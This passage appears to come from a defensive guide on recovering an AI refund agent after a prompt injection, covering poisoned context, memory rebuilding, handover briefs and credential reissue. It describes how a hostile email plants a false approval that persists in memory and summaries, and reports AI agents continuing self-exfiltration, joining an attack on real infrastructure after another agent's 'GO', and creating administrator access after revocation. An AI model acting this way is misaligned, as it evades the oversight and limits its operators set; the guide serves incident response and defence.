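Everything in the context affects each token the model writes, so hidden instructions can keep influencing the agent after it has moved on to other mail, as can a remark the agent itself made two hours earlier.

General figures for how often prompt injections succeed wouldn't help the shop much, because they average over many attempts and the shop has one particular email that has already worked. Suppose one hostile wording in a hundred fools the agent nine times in ten, and the other 99 fool it once in a thousand tries. An email picked at random then succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. But an email that has succeeded once is very probably one of the strong ones, and its chance of succeeding again is about 81 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and the gap shrinks if wordings differ less in strength.)

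The agent may also follow the shop's own rules less reliably as the session grows, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured a related decline in a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The model received a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with a rule to flag any record that had appeared before. Its chance of making a first mistake was about 2 in 1,000 per step before step 200 and about 11 in 1,000 after it. The late mistakes included missing repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier and flagging new records as repeats.

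The refund agent needs the same ability to obey a rule of one refund per order. The exact rates won't carry over to a commercial agent, because they come from a small model with its reasoning switched off, but a restored session would still start at the late end of that curve.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The saved session also contains 14 payments, 14 confirmations, the agent's reasoning about the email, and its statement that the account is approved. Several experiments have tested how such a record affects the next decision.

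*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were given a dictionary of words and numbers. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after a correct history, so length alone was no longer the problem for them, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The paper calls this self-conditioning and suggests that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

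Models that reason before answering did much better. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is probably the best evidence against throwing the context away. But these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while thinking. They could ignore those answers because the dictionary and the list of words were still correct, so they could recalculate the total. The refund agent can't work out whether an account is approved if the only text on the subject is the thief's email and the agent's own repetition of it.

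Reasoning does not seem to help everywhere either. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial problems after conversations in which the assistant had already answered wrongly. Accuracy fell by 37 per cent on average, and it fell for all three models, including Gemini, which could think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. On coding problems, five earlier wrong attempts cut accuracy by 36 per cent, though the study selected problems that each model had already failed once.

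Nam and colleagues also asked the models to take sides on controversial claims. The models abandoned their usual position in 28 per cent of answers when the context showed the opposite view as their own earlier reply, and in 18 per cent when the user held it. On the maths and coding problems, a user's wrong suggestion did somewhat more damage than the model's own mistakes, so a model doesn't always give more weight to its own words. The refund agent's context contains both the thief's claim and the agent's agreement with it.

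*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether models continue harmful behaviour that is already in their history. In each of its 100 scenarios, an agent has taken three harmful steps, such as buying a leaked exam paper, and must choose between two safe and two harmful continuations. The test covered 17 models, with reasoning switched off wherever the provider allowed it. Under neutral instructions, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose a harmful continuation. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 48 per cent of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 76 per cent, though Gemini's figure fell to 47 per cent when the options were reordered.

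Rodríguez Salgado then added one sentence telling the model to stay consistent with its earlier strategy. The four models that had never chosen harm now chose it in 91 to 98 per cent of scenarios. The sentence had little effect after a harmless history, when no model chose harm in more than 8 per cent of scenarios. A shop could easily write something similar by accident, for instance by telling its agent to treat customers in line with earlier decisions. The refund agent also faces a harder problem than these models did, because the 14 refunds look like approved business, while buying a leaked exam is obviously wrong.

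In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control once it believed it had begun one, as *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Anthropic described this as over-deference to a user who, in these cases, was a past instance of the model.

### A message that outweighed a doubt

Text from other agents can also lead an agent to continue a harmful action. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent took this as authorisation and continued despite its earlier doubt.

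OpenAI describes this as an example and does not report how often it happens. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. About 500 of the agents on the board never joined the attack, although some may have lacked the opportunity. So the text in an agent's context influences what the agent does but does not fully determine it.

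An agent's recorded doubts are still a poor basis for restoring its session. The board carried more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a count Redwood Research published with METR. Restoring the sessions of agents that had read it would have brought back the false authorisation along with the doubts. A responder who found doubt in one agent's transcript could not have concluded that the agent was safe to resume, because the agent that obeyed the "GO" had also written down a doubt.

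### What reading the transcript can establish

A reader can show that a passage is harmful by pointing to the hidden instruction in it, but ruling out harm is much harder because a passage's effect depends on the model and the rest of the context.

In the ledger experiment, Qwen3-8B also had to keep count of the records, and it made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant operational prose and invented record codes before each record. The model lost count in all 20 runs, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. Nothing in the block concerned the count, so a reviewer looking for the dangerous passage would have had little reason to pick it.

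A transcript can also look correct when it is wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 1,350 runs in which agents looked up values and entered them in a grid. The agent declared the work finished in 1,074 runs. In 393 of those, the grid held a wrong value and the transcript contained a confirmation that the agent had set it successfully. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such errors go unnoticed because later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, so the output stays consistent with itself.

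Using a model to check the old transcript for errors helps less as transcripts grow. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models had to find the first error in an agent's trajectory, and their accuracy dropped by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of trajectories. A filter trained to spot an attacker's instructions isn't trained to spot false sentences that the agent wrote in good faith. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an agent that kept reading from and writing to its own store of records with no attacker involved. The store became 99 per cent false, though it contained no injected text for a filter to detect.

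Replaying the restored session has the same limit as replaying a fix, since it covers only the situations that the shop thought to test.

### Four ways to repair the transcript

The shop might accept all this and still want to save the session by editing it.

| Repair | What the refund agent would still read |
|---|---|
| Delete the hostile email | The 14 payments and confirmations, and its own sentence that the account is approved |
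| Have a model clean the transcript | Anything the cleaning model took for ordinary business, quite possibly including that sentence |
| Summarise the session | "Refunds to this account are approved", with no sign of who made the claim |
| Add a warning | All of the above, with a correction for this one account |

Deleting the email may make matters worse. The model has some chance of detecting that the approval came from a stranger while the email is there, but without it the approval looks like the shop's own decision.

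Pakhomov and colleagues tested an edit with a similar flaw. They froze agents at 319 points just after a wrong value had gone into the grid, changed the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. In one version, they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, but the grid still held the wrong one. The new model then got 44 per cent of the next few values right, compared with 50 per cent when the history was left unedited.

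A thorough deletion has to cover everything that came from the email. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a scheme for agents that exchange messages. The scheme marks the bad output and any recorded text derived from it as tainted. When it is unclear which message caused the output, it marks every untrusted message that was visible at the time. In the refund agent's session, that could mean every customer letter in the context when the payments began, plus whatever the agent wrote about those letters, which would leave little to restore. The scheme builds a new context instead of restoring the old one, using an approved list: the trusted task, verified claims and a structured record of why the output failed.

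*PropGuard* (2026), a defence for groups of cooperating agents, instructs a model to remove injected passages from a poisoned context and produce a new answer from what remains. This works only if the model finds every injected passage. The model also has to read the hostile text and could be manipulated by it, so it should have no tools. If the agent itself is the source of the problem, PropGuard discards its response and restarts that step from the task description.

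Summaries easily lose the origin of a claim. "A customer wrote that finance had approved these refunds" becomes "refunds approved", which is more dangerous. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* cites earlier work in which contamination survived summarising. Some harnesses also summarise automatically when the context fills up, so the false approval may already have been summarised before anyone at the shop notices the theft.

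The contaminated agent also should not write the handover note. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model wrote notes that carried a harmful aim into the next session, and its successor attempted the harmful action in 72 per cent of replays that gave it the opportunity. An honest summary of a bad session is less dangerous, but the shop can't be sure whether a note is an honest summary or carries a harmful aim.

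Warnings have the best results of the four. When Pakhomov and colleagues left the mistake in place and added a note identifying it and giving the right value, agents got 66 per cent of the next values right, compared with 51 per cent with an empty note of the same length. In Serval's ledger, an invented error in the count persisted in all 20 runs when nobody corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, the model returned to the correct figure within two steps in all 20 runs.

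Both experiments used exact corrections, written by someone who already knew what was wrong. The shop can write "refunds to this account are not approved", but it can't write a note about a false belief that it hasn't found. General reminders have worked less well. When Serval repeated the full rules before each step, the model had made mistakes in recognising repeated records by step 25 of every run. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier totals, some improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and others made new errors while rechecking. Even with the exact note, Pakhomov's agents got about a third of the values wrong, though many of the agents had also reached the step limit.

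### Going back to a point before the attack

The shop could instead restore the session as it stood just before the email arrived, which would remove the email and everything that followed from it. *ElephantAgent* (2026) tests this approach. An auditing model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the session's history and identifies the step at which hostile content first entered, and the system returns to the latest checkpoint before it. All ten recoveries in the test succeeded, with a median time of 1.8 seconds, and so did ten more in which the hostile text arrived through an altered file.

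The auditor found the harmful passage each time, which is evidence against a sweeping version of the third premise. But the test was small and fairly easy. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent, and the clean checkpoint was step 2, so there was little history to search. An agent that handles customer mail for a day has a much longer history. An agent that drifted into misbehaviour with no outsider involved may not have a clean point to return to.

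The operator must also restore all the parts to the same point in time. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that has scanned and cleaned a set of files. If the operator restores the files from before the cleaning but keeps the agent's later record that they are safe, the agent may release the malicious files as verified. The shop would make the same mistake if it restored an old mailbox containing the hostile email but kept the agent's notes that it had screened all the mail.

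To save time, model servers also keep a KV cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) warns that this stored state can outlast a rollback of the visible text. An operator that runs its own model should clear the cache, or an email that no longer appears in the transcript may still influence the agent.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures whether a rollback is complete against the derived items that somebody has discovered. The shop can therefore remove every trace it knows of and still miss one. Starting with an empty context avoids this problem, at least for the context itself, because the shop doesn't have to find the traces there.

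### What a clean start costs

Emptying the context doesn't undo anything the agent has done, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out. Suppose the shop cut off the refund agent after it had paid an honest customer $60 but before it had replied to them. A fresh agent would find an unanswered refund request and might pay it again.

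In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues froze an agent just after it had changed a database in a set of simulated everyday apps, then varied whether the change was actually there and whether the history reported success or failure. When the change was missing, agents completed 28 per cent of tasks if the history falsely reported success, against 45 per cent if it truthfully reported failure. When the change was there, they completed 49 per cent with a truthful report of success and 38 per cent with a false report of failure. The fresh refund agent therefore needs to learn what has actually happened from a source other than the old transcript.

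The shop can put together a handover from records that the agent could not alter, with none of it written by the old agent. The mail server shows which messages have no reply, and the payment provider's ledger shows which of their senders have already received money. The rules come from the shop's configuration. A person removes the hostile email from the queue and checks any payment that has no matching reply.

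If a clean start takes someone 40 minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $20. Restoring the old context is cheaper only if the extra risk of a repeat, multiplied by the loss, is less than $20. With $2,660 at stake, the extra risk would have to be below 0.75 per cent. Showing this would take about 400 replays without a repeat, which would probably cost more than $20.

With the account cap already in place at the payment provider, a repeat would cost only $190. The break-even risk rises to about 10.5 per cent, and 27 clean replays would be enough. Better outside limits therefore weaken the shop's financial case for throwing the context away. This calculation assumes that the thief has only one account and that refunds are the only thing a misled agent could get wrong.

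### When the old context is worth keeping

For some agents the fourth premise is false. An agent that has worked on a mathematical proof for nine days may hold partial results and a list of failed approaches that exist nowhere else. If it cannot affect anything outside its workspace, a repeat of the incident might do very little harm, while starting again would take another nine days of computing.

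A harmless fault is another exception. If the 14 refunds happened only because the harness resent a slow payment, the context contains no hostile text, and reloading it after the repair is reasonable. It still contains 14 payments for one request, which the model might take as a precedent, so the shop should add a note explaining exactly what caused the duplicates. Corrections of this kind worked in the experiments, and the shop can write one here because it knows precisely what went wrong.

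If containment stops an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, the plan for finishing may exist only in the agent's context. Leaving the records split could do more harm than the incident did. A person can read the plan in the old transcript and finish the move by hand, or check each remaining step and then give the steps to a fresh agent.

In all these cases, the investigators' isolated copy of the transcript should stay unedited, because a transcript cleaned for reuse is poor evidence of what happened. Any model that helps read the isolated copy should have no credentials and no tools that reach the live system.

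The operator of the proof-writing agent can also use the same isolated copy to recover valuable work. The operator reloads the old context there, with no connection to anything else, and has the agent write out its results. Those results are still text from a contaminated session, so only the parts that someone can check independently should go into the new one. A proof checker can check the proofs, tests that the agent didn't write can check the code, and a person can recompute the figures. The agent's opinion that a certain approach is hopeless can't be checked this way, and losing it may mean repeating some of the nine days' work.

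## Rebuilding memory and configuration from trusted sources

When the refund agent begins its first new session, the harness loads the startup instructions, the tool descriptions and whichever notes seem relevant to the day's mail from disk into the empty context window. If the "pre-approved" note is among them, discarding the old session achieved nothing.

The refund agent's false note is both latent and durable, as Matsuoka (2026) defines those terms in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. A planted condition is latent if it changes what an agent will do in future but stays inactive in ordinary use, and durable if clearing the context doesn't remove it.

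Matsuoka also summarises an experiment in which researchers planted such text in the startup file of an agent running on a widely used, unmodified framework, then restarted the agent five times. The text survived all five restarts in all 90 trials. The researchers didn't test further restarts, but text in a file presumably stays there until somebody removes it. They also found that a filter could block the harmful command and still leave the planted text in place. Such an agent looks healthy but may do harm months later, when somebody widens its permissions. A week without incidents after a restart is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean.

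### What outlasts a session

| What persists | Known-good source | Check before the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | The records that the notes are about, such as orders and payments | Does a record that the agent didn't write support the note? Does the note still carry its expiry date? |
| Summaries | The cleaned notes | Does every claim in the new summary have a note behind it? |
| Retrieval index (a searchable copy of documents, cut into pieces) | The cleaned documents, indexed afresh | Does a search for the planted claim find anything? Does every entry match a current document? |
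| Files in the agent's workspace | The shop's own copies, or the original sender | Which files changed after the attack, and who changed them? |
| Startup instructions | The version in a code repository that the agent can't write to | Does the installed text match it line by line? |
| Installed skills | A release that somebody has reviewed | Do the fingerprints match? Are there extra files? |
| Tool descriptions | The text that the shop approved when it connected the tool | Do the fingerprints match? |
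| Scheduled jobs | The shop's own list of jobs | Does every job on the machine appear on the list, with a person responsible for it? |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Fingerprints work for checking skills and tool descriptions, which should be identical to an approved copy, but not for notes, which are supposed to change every day. Matsuoka recommends reconstructing the notes from records of known origin and warns against restoring the old database whole. He would restore startup instructions from signed copies that the agent can't reach. After an incident involving a bad skill, he would also rebuild the software it ran in and replace every key it could have used.

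The question about expiry dates comes from an example in *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). A supplier's document contains a payment instruction that holds only until 30 June. The agent stores the account details without the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. A reviewer who read only the stored sentence would see an ordinary supplier preference.

Even an official release can be compromised. Matsuoka recounts that in July 2025 an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. A syntax error kept the instruction from running, and Amazon soon published a clean version, but anyone who reinstalled from the official source in between would have installed the malicious code. The table therefore specifies a release that somebody has reviewed.

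Startup settings and jobs deserve the same suspicion as notes. In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages wrote itself into the startup settings of coding agents and text editors. It ran before the user typed anything, and it searched the disk for other projects to copy itself into. Replacing the model or clearing the conversation would not have removed it.

The list of notes may also be longer than the shop thinks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory. In Matsuoka's summary, an agent may save text in response to a request in the conversation, because of an instruction in its system prompt, when it compresses a long context, or when it turns past experience into a procedure. If the shop searches only for notes that the agent saved on request, it covers only the first channel.

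The shop should stop scheduled jobs first, even though they come last in the table. Otherwise, the job that writes the weekly summary may run during the clean-up and copy the false note into a new summary.

### Wipe, snapshot, removal and replay

| Method | What can remain | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | Nothing in the wiped store, but another agent or a backup can refill it | Every note |
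| Return to a snapshot | Anything planted before the snapshot | Every note made since |
| Removal of selected entries | Anything that nobody suspected, including text derived from the removed entries | The good facts that the removed entries also contained |
| Removal, then replay of the clean history | Anything that nobody traced | Little, if the records are complete |

A full wipe is probably right for the refund agent. If it has 400 notes, one person spending 20 seconds on each can compare them all with the order records in a little over two hours, which costs about $67 at $30 an hour. The shop wipes the agent's memory and restores only the notes that the records support. More elaborate methods are worthwhile when the memory holds years of work or far more text than anyone can read.

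The usual mistake in restoring from a snapshot is to choose the last one taken before the incident was discovered, rather than the last one taken before it began. Suppose a hostile email plants a false note in the agent's memory on Tuesday 3 March, and the shop notices the theft on Thursday the 12th. Wednesday night's backup contains the false note, which is already eight days old. The shop needs the backup from the night of Monday the 2nd, and restoring it loses nine days of legitimate notes. If the shop keeps only seven nightly backups, the one it needs no longer exists.

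The date of the first theft may also be too late a cutoff for choosing a snapshot. An attacker can plant a note in the agent's memory in February and use it in March. The payment ledger would then show when the money left, but not when the memory was corrupted. The snapshot has to predate the oldest suspect entry. If investigators can't date that entry with confidence, they have to use an earlier snapshot and lose more of the agent's memory.

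### Following every link from the note

Removing selected entries keeps more of the good memory, provided the shop also finds everything the agents made from those entries. The stored items form a graph, with an arrow from each item to every item derived from it. If *R* is the set of suspect items, the shop has to deal with *D(R)*, which contains *R* and everything reachable from *R* along the arrows.

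1. Stop every job, agent and synchronisation service that writes to the store, and copy the store with its links. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the October 2026 survey, puts this ahead of deletion because deleting an item can destroy the evidence of what came from it.
2. Mark the suspect items. In doubtful cases, mark the item.
3. Follow the arrows from each marked item and mark whatever they lead to. Repeat until a pass marks nothing new.
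4. Hide the whole marked set from every agent.
5. Work through the set from oldest to newest. If an item also had clean inputs, make it again from those alone. If it had none, drop it. If nobody can separate the step that produced it from the hostile text, return that part of the store to a clean snapshot and replay the legitimate history from there.
6. Test the result.

Suppose the refund agent also saved a harmless note in its 3 March session, saying that a customer called Ruiz wants deliveries on Fridays. On Sunday 8 March, a scheduled job condensed the week's 40 notes into a summary that included the line "some accounts have standing approval for refunds". The next morning, a second agent, which handles payment disputes, read the summary and saved a rule not to query repeated refunds to approved accounts.

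| Item | Made from | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile email | An outsider wrote it | Marked by hand, kept only as evidence |
| Note on the pre-approved account | The email | Dropped, as it has no clean input |
| Note on Ruiz's deliveries | Ruiz's letter, with the hostile email also in the context | Made again from the letter alone |
| Weekly summary | 40 notes | Made again from the 38 unmarked notes and the new note on Ruiz |
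| Second agent's rule | The summary | Dropped, as the new summary gives no basis for it |

If the shop had deleted only the false note, the summary and the rule would have remained. The summary is arguably worse than the note because it extends the false approval from one account to "some accounts". The second agent never saw the hostile email, so a search of its mail would not find it.

Cleaning the memory doesn't reverse what the agents did while relying on it. Between 9 and 12 March the second agent may have closed disputes that it should have queried, so somebody has to review those cases in the dispute records.

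Because the summary draws on stored notes, the shop can run the job again without the false note. If each week's summary had started from the previous week's, every later summary would derive from the false note, and the shop would have to redo them all in order.

### When a link is missing

The method depends on knowing where information came from, and an agent's notes can lose that record as easily as its summaries can. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that once an agent has put an outside page into its own words, the note looks like the agent's own harmless memory.

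Suppose the summary job recorded its own name and the date but not the notes it used. A search starting from the hostile email reaches the false note and stops, so the summary and the second agent's rule both count as clean. One missing link hides everything beyond it, so even good records can fail over a long chain. If the software records each link nine times in ten, it has a 73 per cent chance of recording all three links between the email and the second agent's rule.

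As with a tainted session, the cautious remedy is to assume that the item came from everything its writer could read at the time. For the shop, this means marking most of what either agent has written since 3 March, which makes the careful method little different from restoring a snapshot. That may still be the right decision, but the shop should know that it would be discarding so much because records are missing, not because the attack was large.

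*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' memories and reports that, in its own benchmark, the format's provenance field helped most in recovering a poisoned store. But a label on a whole entry can't separate good information from bad within it. For example, a single note might say that Ruiz wants Friday deliveries and has standing approval for refunds. If only the delivery preference is genuine, no single label is right for the whole note, and a person has to split it.

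*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) takes a different approach to memories that mix good and bad content. It proposes gradually weakening suspicious records while reinforcing harmless ones, so that a wrong suspicion does less damage than outright deletion would. This could suit an agent that recommends films. But a partly weakened note can still trigger a $190 refund, so the shop would have to keep the payment tool switched off until the weakening was complete, and hiding the note at once would be faster.

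A rebuild is also a good time to add any labels the old memory lacked. Each new item should carry its source, the items it was derived from and what an agent may use it for, so that a customer's letter can support a delivery preference but never a payment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* reports a test of such authority labels in which unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero over 350 pairs of cases. The agent completed about 40 per cent of its authorised tasks with or without the labels, so they didn't measurably reduce its performance, though the agent wasn't very capable even without them. The test measured only prevention, not whether the labels help to remove a false memory that has already been planted.

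### An experiment with removal and replay

Few researchers have measured recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, found some means of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and none of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* reports both for a small experiment.

Uyar's agent has tools only for searching and reading local files. Every memory it stores lists the items it came from. Each test runs over four sessions. In the first, the agent reads a file containing a planted instruction, and in the second it does ordinary work and adds harmless memories. Uyar then tells the recovery system which item is suspect. The third session tests whether the agent still follows the planted instruction, and the fourth tests whether it can still use a harmless fact from earlier.

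The larger part of the experiment covered eight chains of tasks, two kinds of memory and two versions of the attack, which gives 32 poisoned histories. Uyar ran six procedures on each, 192 runs in all, with fixed rules standing in for a language model. On the openly worded attacks, the results for a memory made of separate entries were:

- With no recovery, the attack always continued.
- A full reset, deletion of the suspect item, and removal of everything derived from it all stopped the attack. The agent then failed every question in the fourth session.
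- A return to a snapshot followed by replay of the later history stopped the attack and kept 75 per cent accuracy on those questions. It took 17 model calls after detection.
- Removal followed by selective replay did equally well with 9 calls.

The run without recovery also took 8 calls, so the follow-up sessions must account for these. The repair itself therefore seems to have taken about one call with selective replay and nine with the snapshot. The unrecovered agent failed the fourth session too, although nobody had deleted anything from its memory. The score therefore measures whether the agent can use an old fact, which is slightly different from whether the fact is still stored.

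In this simulation, deleting the suspect item stopped the attack as reliably as removing everything derived from it, which complicates the argument about derived items. However, the simulation can't show how often a surviving summary would revive an attack, because Uyar counts that deletion among the methods that discard everything the agent carried forward.

Uyar then repeated the strongest cases with a real model, the small, open Qwen2.5 14B. Two task chains each ran three times without recovery and three times with selective replay. The attack still worked in all six runs without recovery but failed in all six with selective replay, where the agent also answered the follow-up and memory questions correctly.

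In one of the two chains, a travel assistant had read a file containing an instruction to consult a restricted document whenever somebody asked about reimbursement. It stored that instruction along with a harmless fact about contractors' allowances. Recovery withdrew four stored items and replayed two of the steps that had written them. The assistant went back to using the public travel policy and retained the fact that contractors could claim $45 a day for meals. Plain deletion would also have removed that fact, because it came from the same session as the planted instruction.

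If the repair had no effect, all six successful attacks would fall in the unrecovered group about once in 924 times, so it very probably worked on these two chains. The evidence that it would work elsewhere is weaker. Even if the six recovered runs were independent cases, the failure rate could be as high as 39 per cent, and they were only two cases run three times each. Uyar also chose the settings in which the method had done best, and reports that live runs with running summaries were less stable. In the simulation, selective replay on that kind of memory always fell back to the snapshot and used the same 17 calls.

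Uyar also proves that the repaired memory doesn't depend on the suspect items, given four assumptions: all influence between sessions passes through recorded items, the record of links is complete, the suspect set includes every true source of contamination, and replay gives the same output from the same inputs. A language model breaks the last assumption whenever it words a summary differently. This probably matters least to the shop, because a differently worded summary of clean notes is still clean. The third assumption is much harder to meet, because the shop has to identify the sources through its investigation and may miss a second email. In the experiment, the recovery system was given the true sources, usually a single malicious file.

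### Testing the rebuilt memory

Removing a poisoned memory seems to work once somebody has identified the right entry. *MemPoison* (2026) compared agents' answers before and after removing a known poisoned memory, and its measure of poisoned behaviour fell below 3 per cent at every level of the test. In a further test, deleting the entry from the store itself and running the search again supported the same conclusion.

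Leaving the clean-up to the agent works less well. Chen and colleagues ran 310 poisoning cases on each of 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system, and the malicious content persisted in 84.2 per cent of cases. When the agents were then asked in general terms to repair their memory, they removed the poison and kept all the required good memories in only 56.1 per cent of the poisoned cases. Chen and colleagues judged each repair by comparing the stored memory before and after, and gave no credit for an agent's claim that it had deleted something; the shop should do the same.

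The shop should also search its memory stores in two ways, by asking the agent about refund approvals and by searching the raw files for the account number and phrases such as "standing approval". The agent's search may rank the false note eleventh and show only ten results. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent's ordinary search returns and what a reader can recover directly from the surviving objects. It also warns that summaries, indexes and copies can bring contamination back after an apparent clean-up.

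The tester then replays requests to both agents in isolation, using the thief's account and other accounts that claim approval. At least one replay should use a copy with the false note deliberately put back. If the agent behaves well even then, the test can't detect the problem, and passing it with clean memory proves nothing. The tester also asks about Ruiz's deliveries to check whether the good notes survived.

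The shop should run the whole set again after the next weekly summary. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* found little research on whether repairs hold once an agent starts learning again, and Matsuoka warns that another agent or a backup can recontaminate a repaired agent. The survey also notes that an attacker needs only one working path, while a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the influence might reappear. The test report should therefore list the stores that testers checked and those they could not reach, such as a partner company's copy of the summary.

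### The handover brief

With its notes wiped or rebuilt, the agent still doesn't know where the work stands. A person tells it in a handover brief, which states the task, the completed work and the open transactions. For the refund agent, it might read:

> **Task:** Answer the 23 letters on the attached list, oldest first.  
> **Completed:** Nine refunds have been paid and are listed with their payment references. Do not pay them again.  
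> **Open:** The shop refunded $60 for order 5117 on 11 March but sent no reply. Write to the customer, but do not pay again.  
> **Unclear:** The agent requested a $45 refund for order 5142 on 12 March, and the payment service lists it as pending. Do nothing on this order until a person has settled it.  
> **Rules:** Each order can have only one refund. No account has standing approval.

The "unclear" entry guards against a second payment. *Always-On Agents* describes the same danger when an operator restores a saved state. The agent can regenerate an old request, which the outside service treats as new, so an irreversible action happens twice. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a safeguard, AID-Guard, that keeps the original authorisation reserved while the outcome is unknown and allows a second attempt only after confirmation that the first had no effect. The shop can follow the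 same rule by hand, by asking the payment provider what happened to the $45 and keeping the order off the agent's list until the provider answers.

The payment ledger and the mail server's log can supply the information for the brief, because the agent wrote neither. The customer database may not be safe to use, even though it is a separate system, because the agent could mark cases there as resolved, and a "resolved" flag may therefore record only the agent's own claim.

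Trusted systems can hold untrusted text too. An order record includes the delivery instructions that the customer typed, and a thief can type commands for the agent there as easily as in an email. The brief should copy order numbers, amounts, dates and payment references and leave out free text. If the agent needs the customer's words to write a reply, it can read them in the letter it is answering, under any limits the shop sets on outside text.

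The main objections are that people also make mistakes in briefs, and that the old agent may have known things no ledger contains, such as a promise to a customer that her replacement would arrive before a birthday. If the agent made the promise in writing, somebody can find it by reading the sent mail. Nobody can write a brief like this by hand for 3,000 open letters. At that scale, a script can compile the list from the ledger and the mail log, while a person settles the unclear transactions and checks a sample of the others. The script should not use a language model, because matching payments to letters by order number doesn't need one.

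## Issuing new credentials with fewer permissions

The refund agent now has clean notes and a handover brief, but it can't open the mailbox or look up an order without new credentials. Its old payment key could send up to $200 to any account at any hour, and it stayed valid until the shop cancelled it. If the new key has the same permissions, the next hostile email may cost the shop as much as the last one.

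### Changing a key without changing its power

| Action | What it means | In the refund agent | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke | Make the service refuse a credential | The payment provider refuses the old key | The agent can't pay refunds |
| Rotate | Replace the secret and keep its permissions | A new key, still good for $200 to any account | The agent has as much power as before |
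| Reissue | Give a credential to an agent that has none | The rebuilt agent receives a payment key | Whatever power the shop attaches to it |
| Narrow | Reduce what a credential permits | The key can only refund an order to the card that paid for it | Less power, even if the secret leaks |

Rotating a leaked key stops the thief's copy from working. But nobody stole the refund agent's key, and a misled agent could pay false refunds just as easily with a new one. Even after a theft, rotation alone isn't enough. If the stolen key could refund any account, a replacement with the same permissions can too, and the next theft will be as expensive.

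The shop should revoke the old credentials during containment, rebuild the agent, and only then issue new ones. If a malicious skill is still on the agent's machine and sends the harness's settings to an outsider every hour, a key issued at nine reaches the outsider by ten, and the shop is less likely to suspect a key it just changed. The rebuild doesn't need live credentials, because replays run against a stand-in for the payment service and a person can export the ledger under their own login.

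### Finding every credential

An agent can usually reach more credentials than its settings list. The shop has to look for:

- keys that services issued to the agent itself, for the mailbox, the order database and the payment service;
- access tokens borrowed from users, which let the agent act under an employee's name;
- refresh tokens, which the harness exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire;
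- secrets the agent could read, such as a password that a colleague typed into an order record;
- accounts, keys and automated jobs that the agent or an intruder created during the incident.

Each service's own list of issued credentials is the best source for keys and tokens, because the harness's settings omit anything that somebody set up by hand and forgot. Secrets stored as readable text in other records are harder to find. In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's chat agent, to export data from Drift customers' Salesforce databases. According to Google's advisory on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. A customer who revoked Drift's tokens still had to find every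 password typed into a support case. Larsen and colleagues recommend searching the records for words such as "password", "secret" and "key", and running a scanner that recognises the usual formats of secrets.

Accounts that an intruder or agent has added are easy to miss because they don't appear on any old list. Notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center* state that the intruder had earlier got into the company's GitHub account, which held its code, and had added a guest user and set up automated jobs called workflows. Changing every existing password would have left the guest user in place. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents also created new administrator access after the company had revoked their credentials. The shop can look for such additions by comparing each service's current users, keys and jobs with a list from before 3 March, the day of the hostile email.

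If the shop can't tell whether the agent read a particular secret, it should assume the agent did and replace the secret. Replacing a password takes a few minutes, while proving that no session ever loaded an order record could take days.
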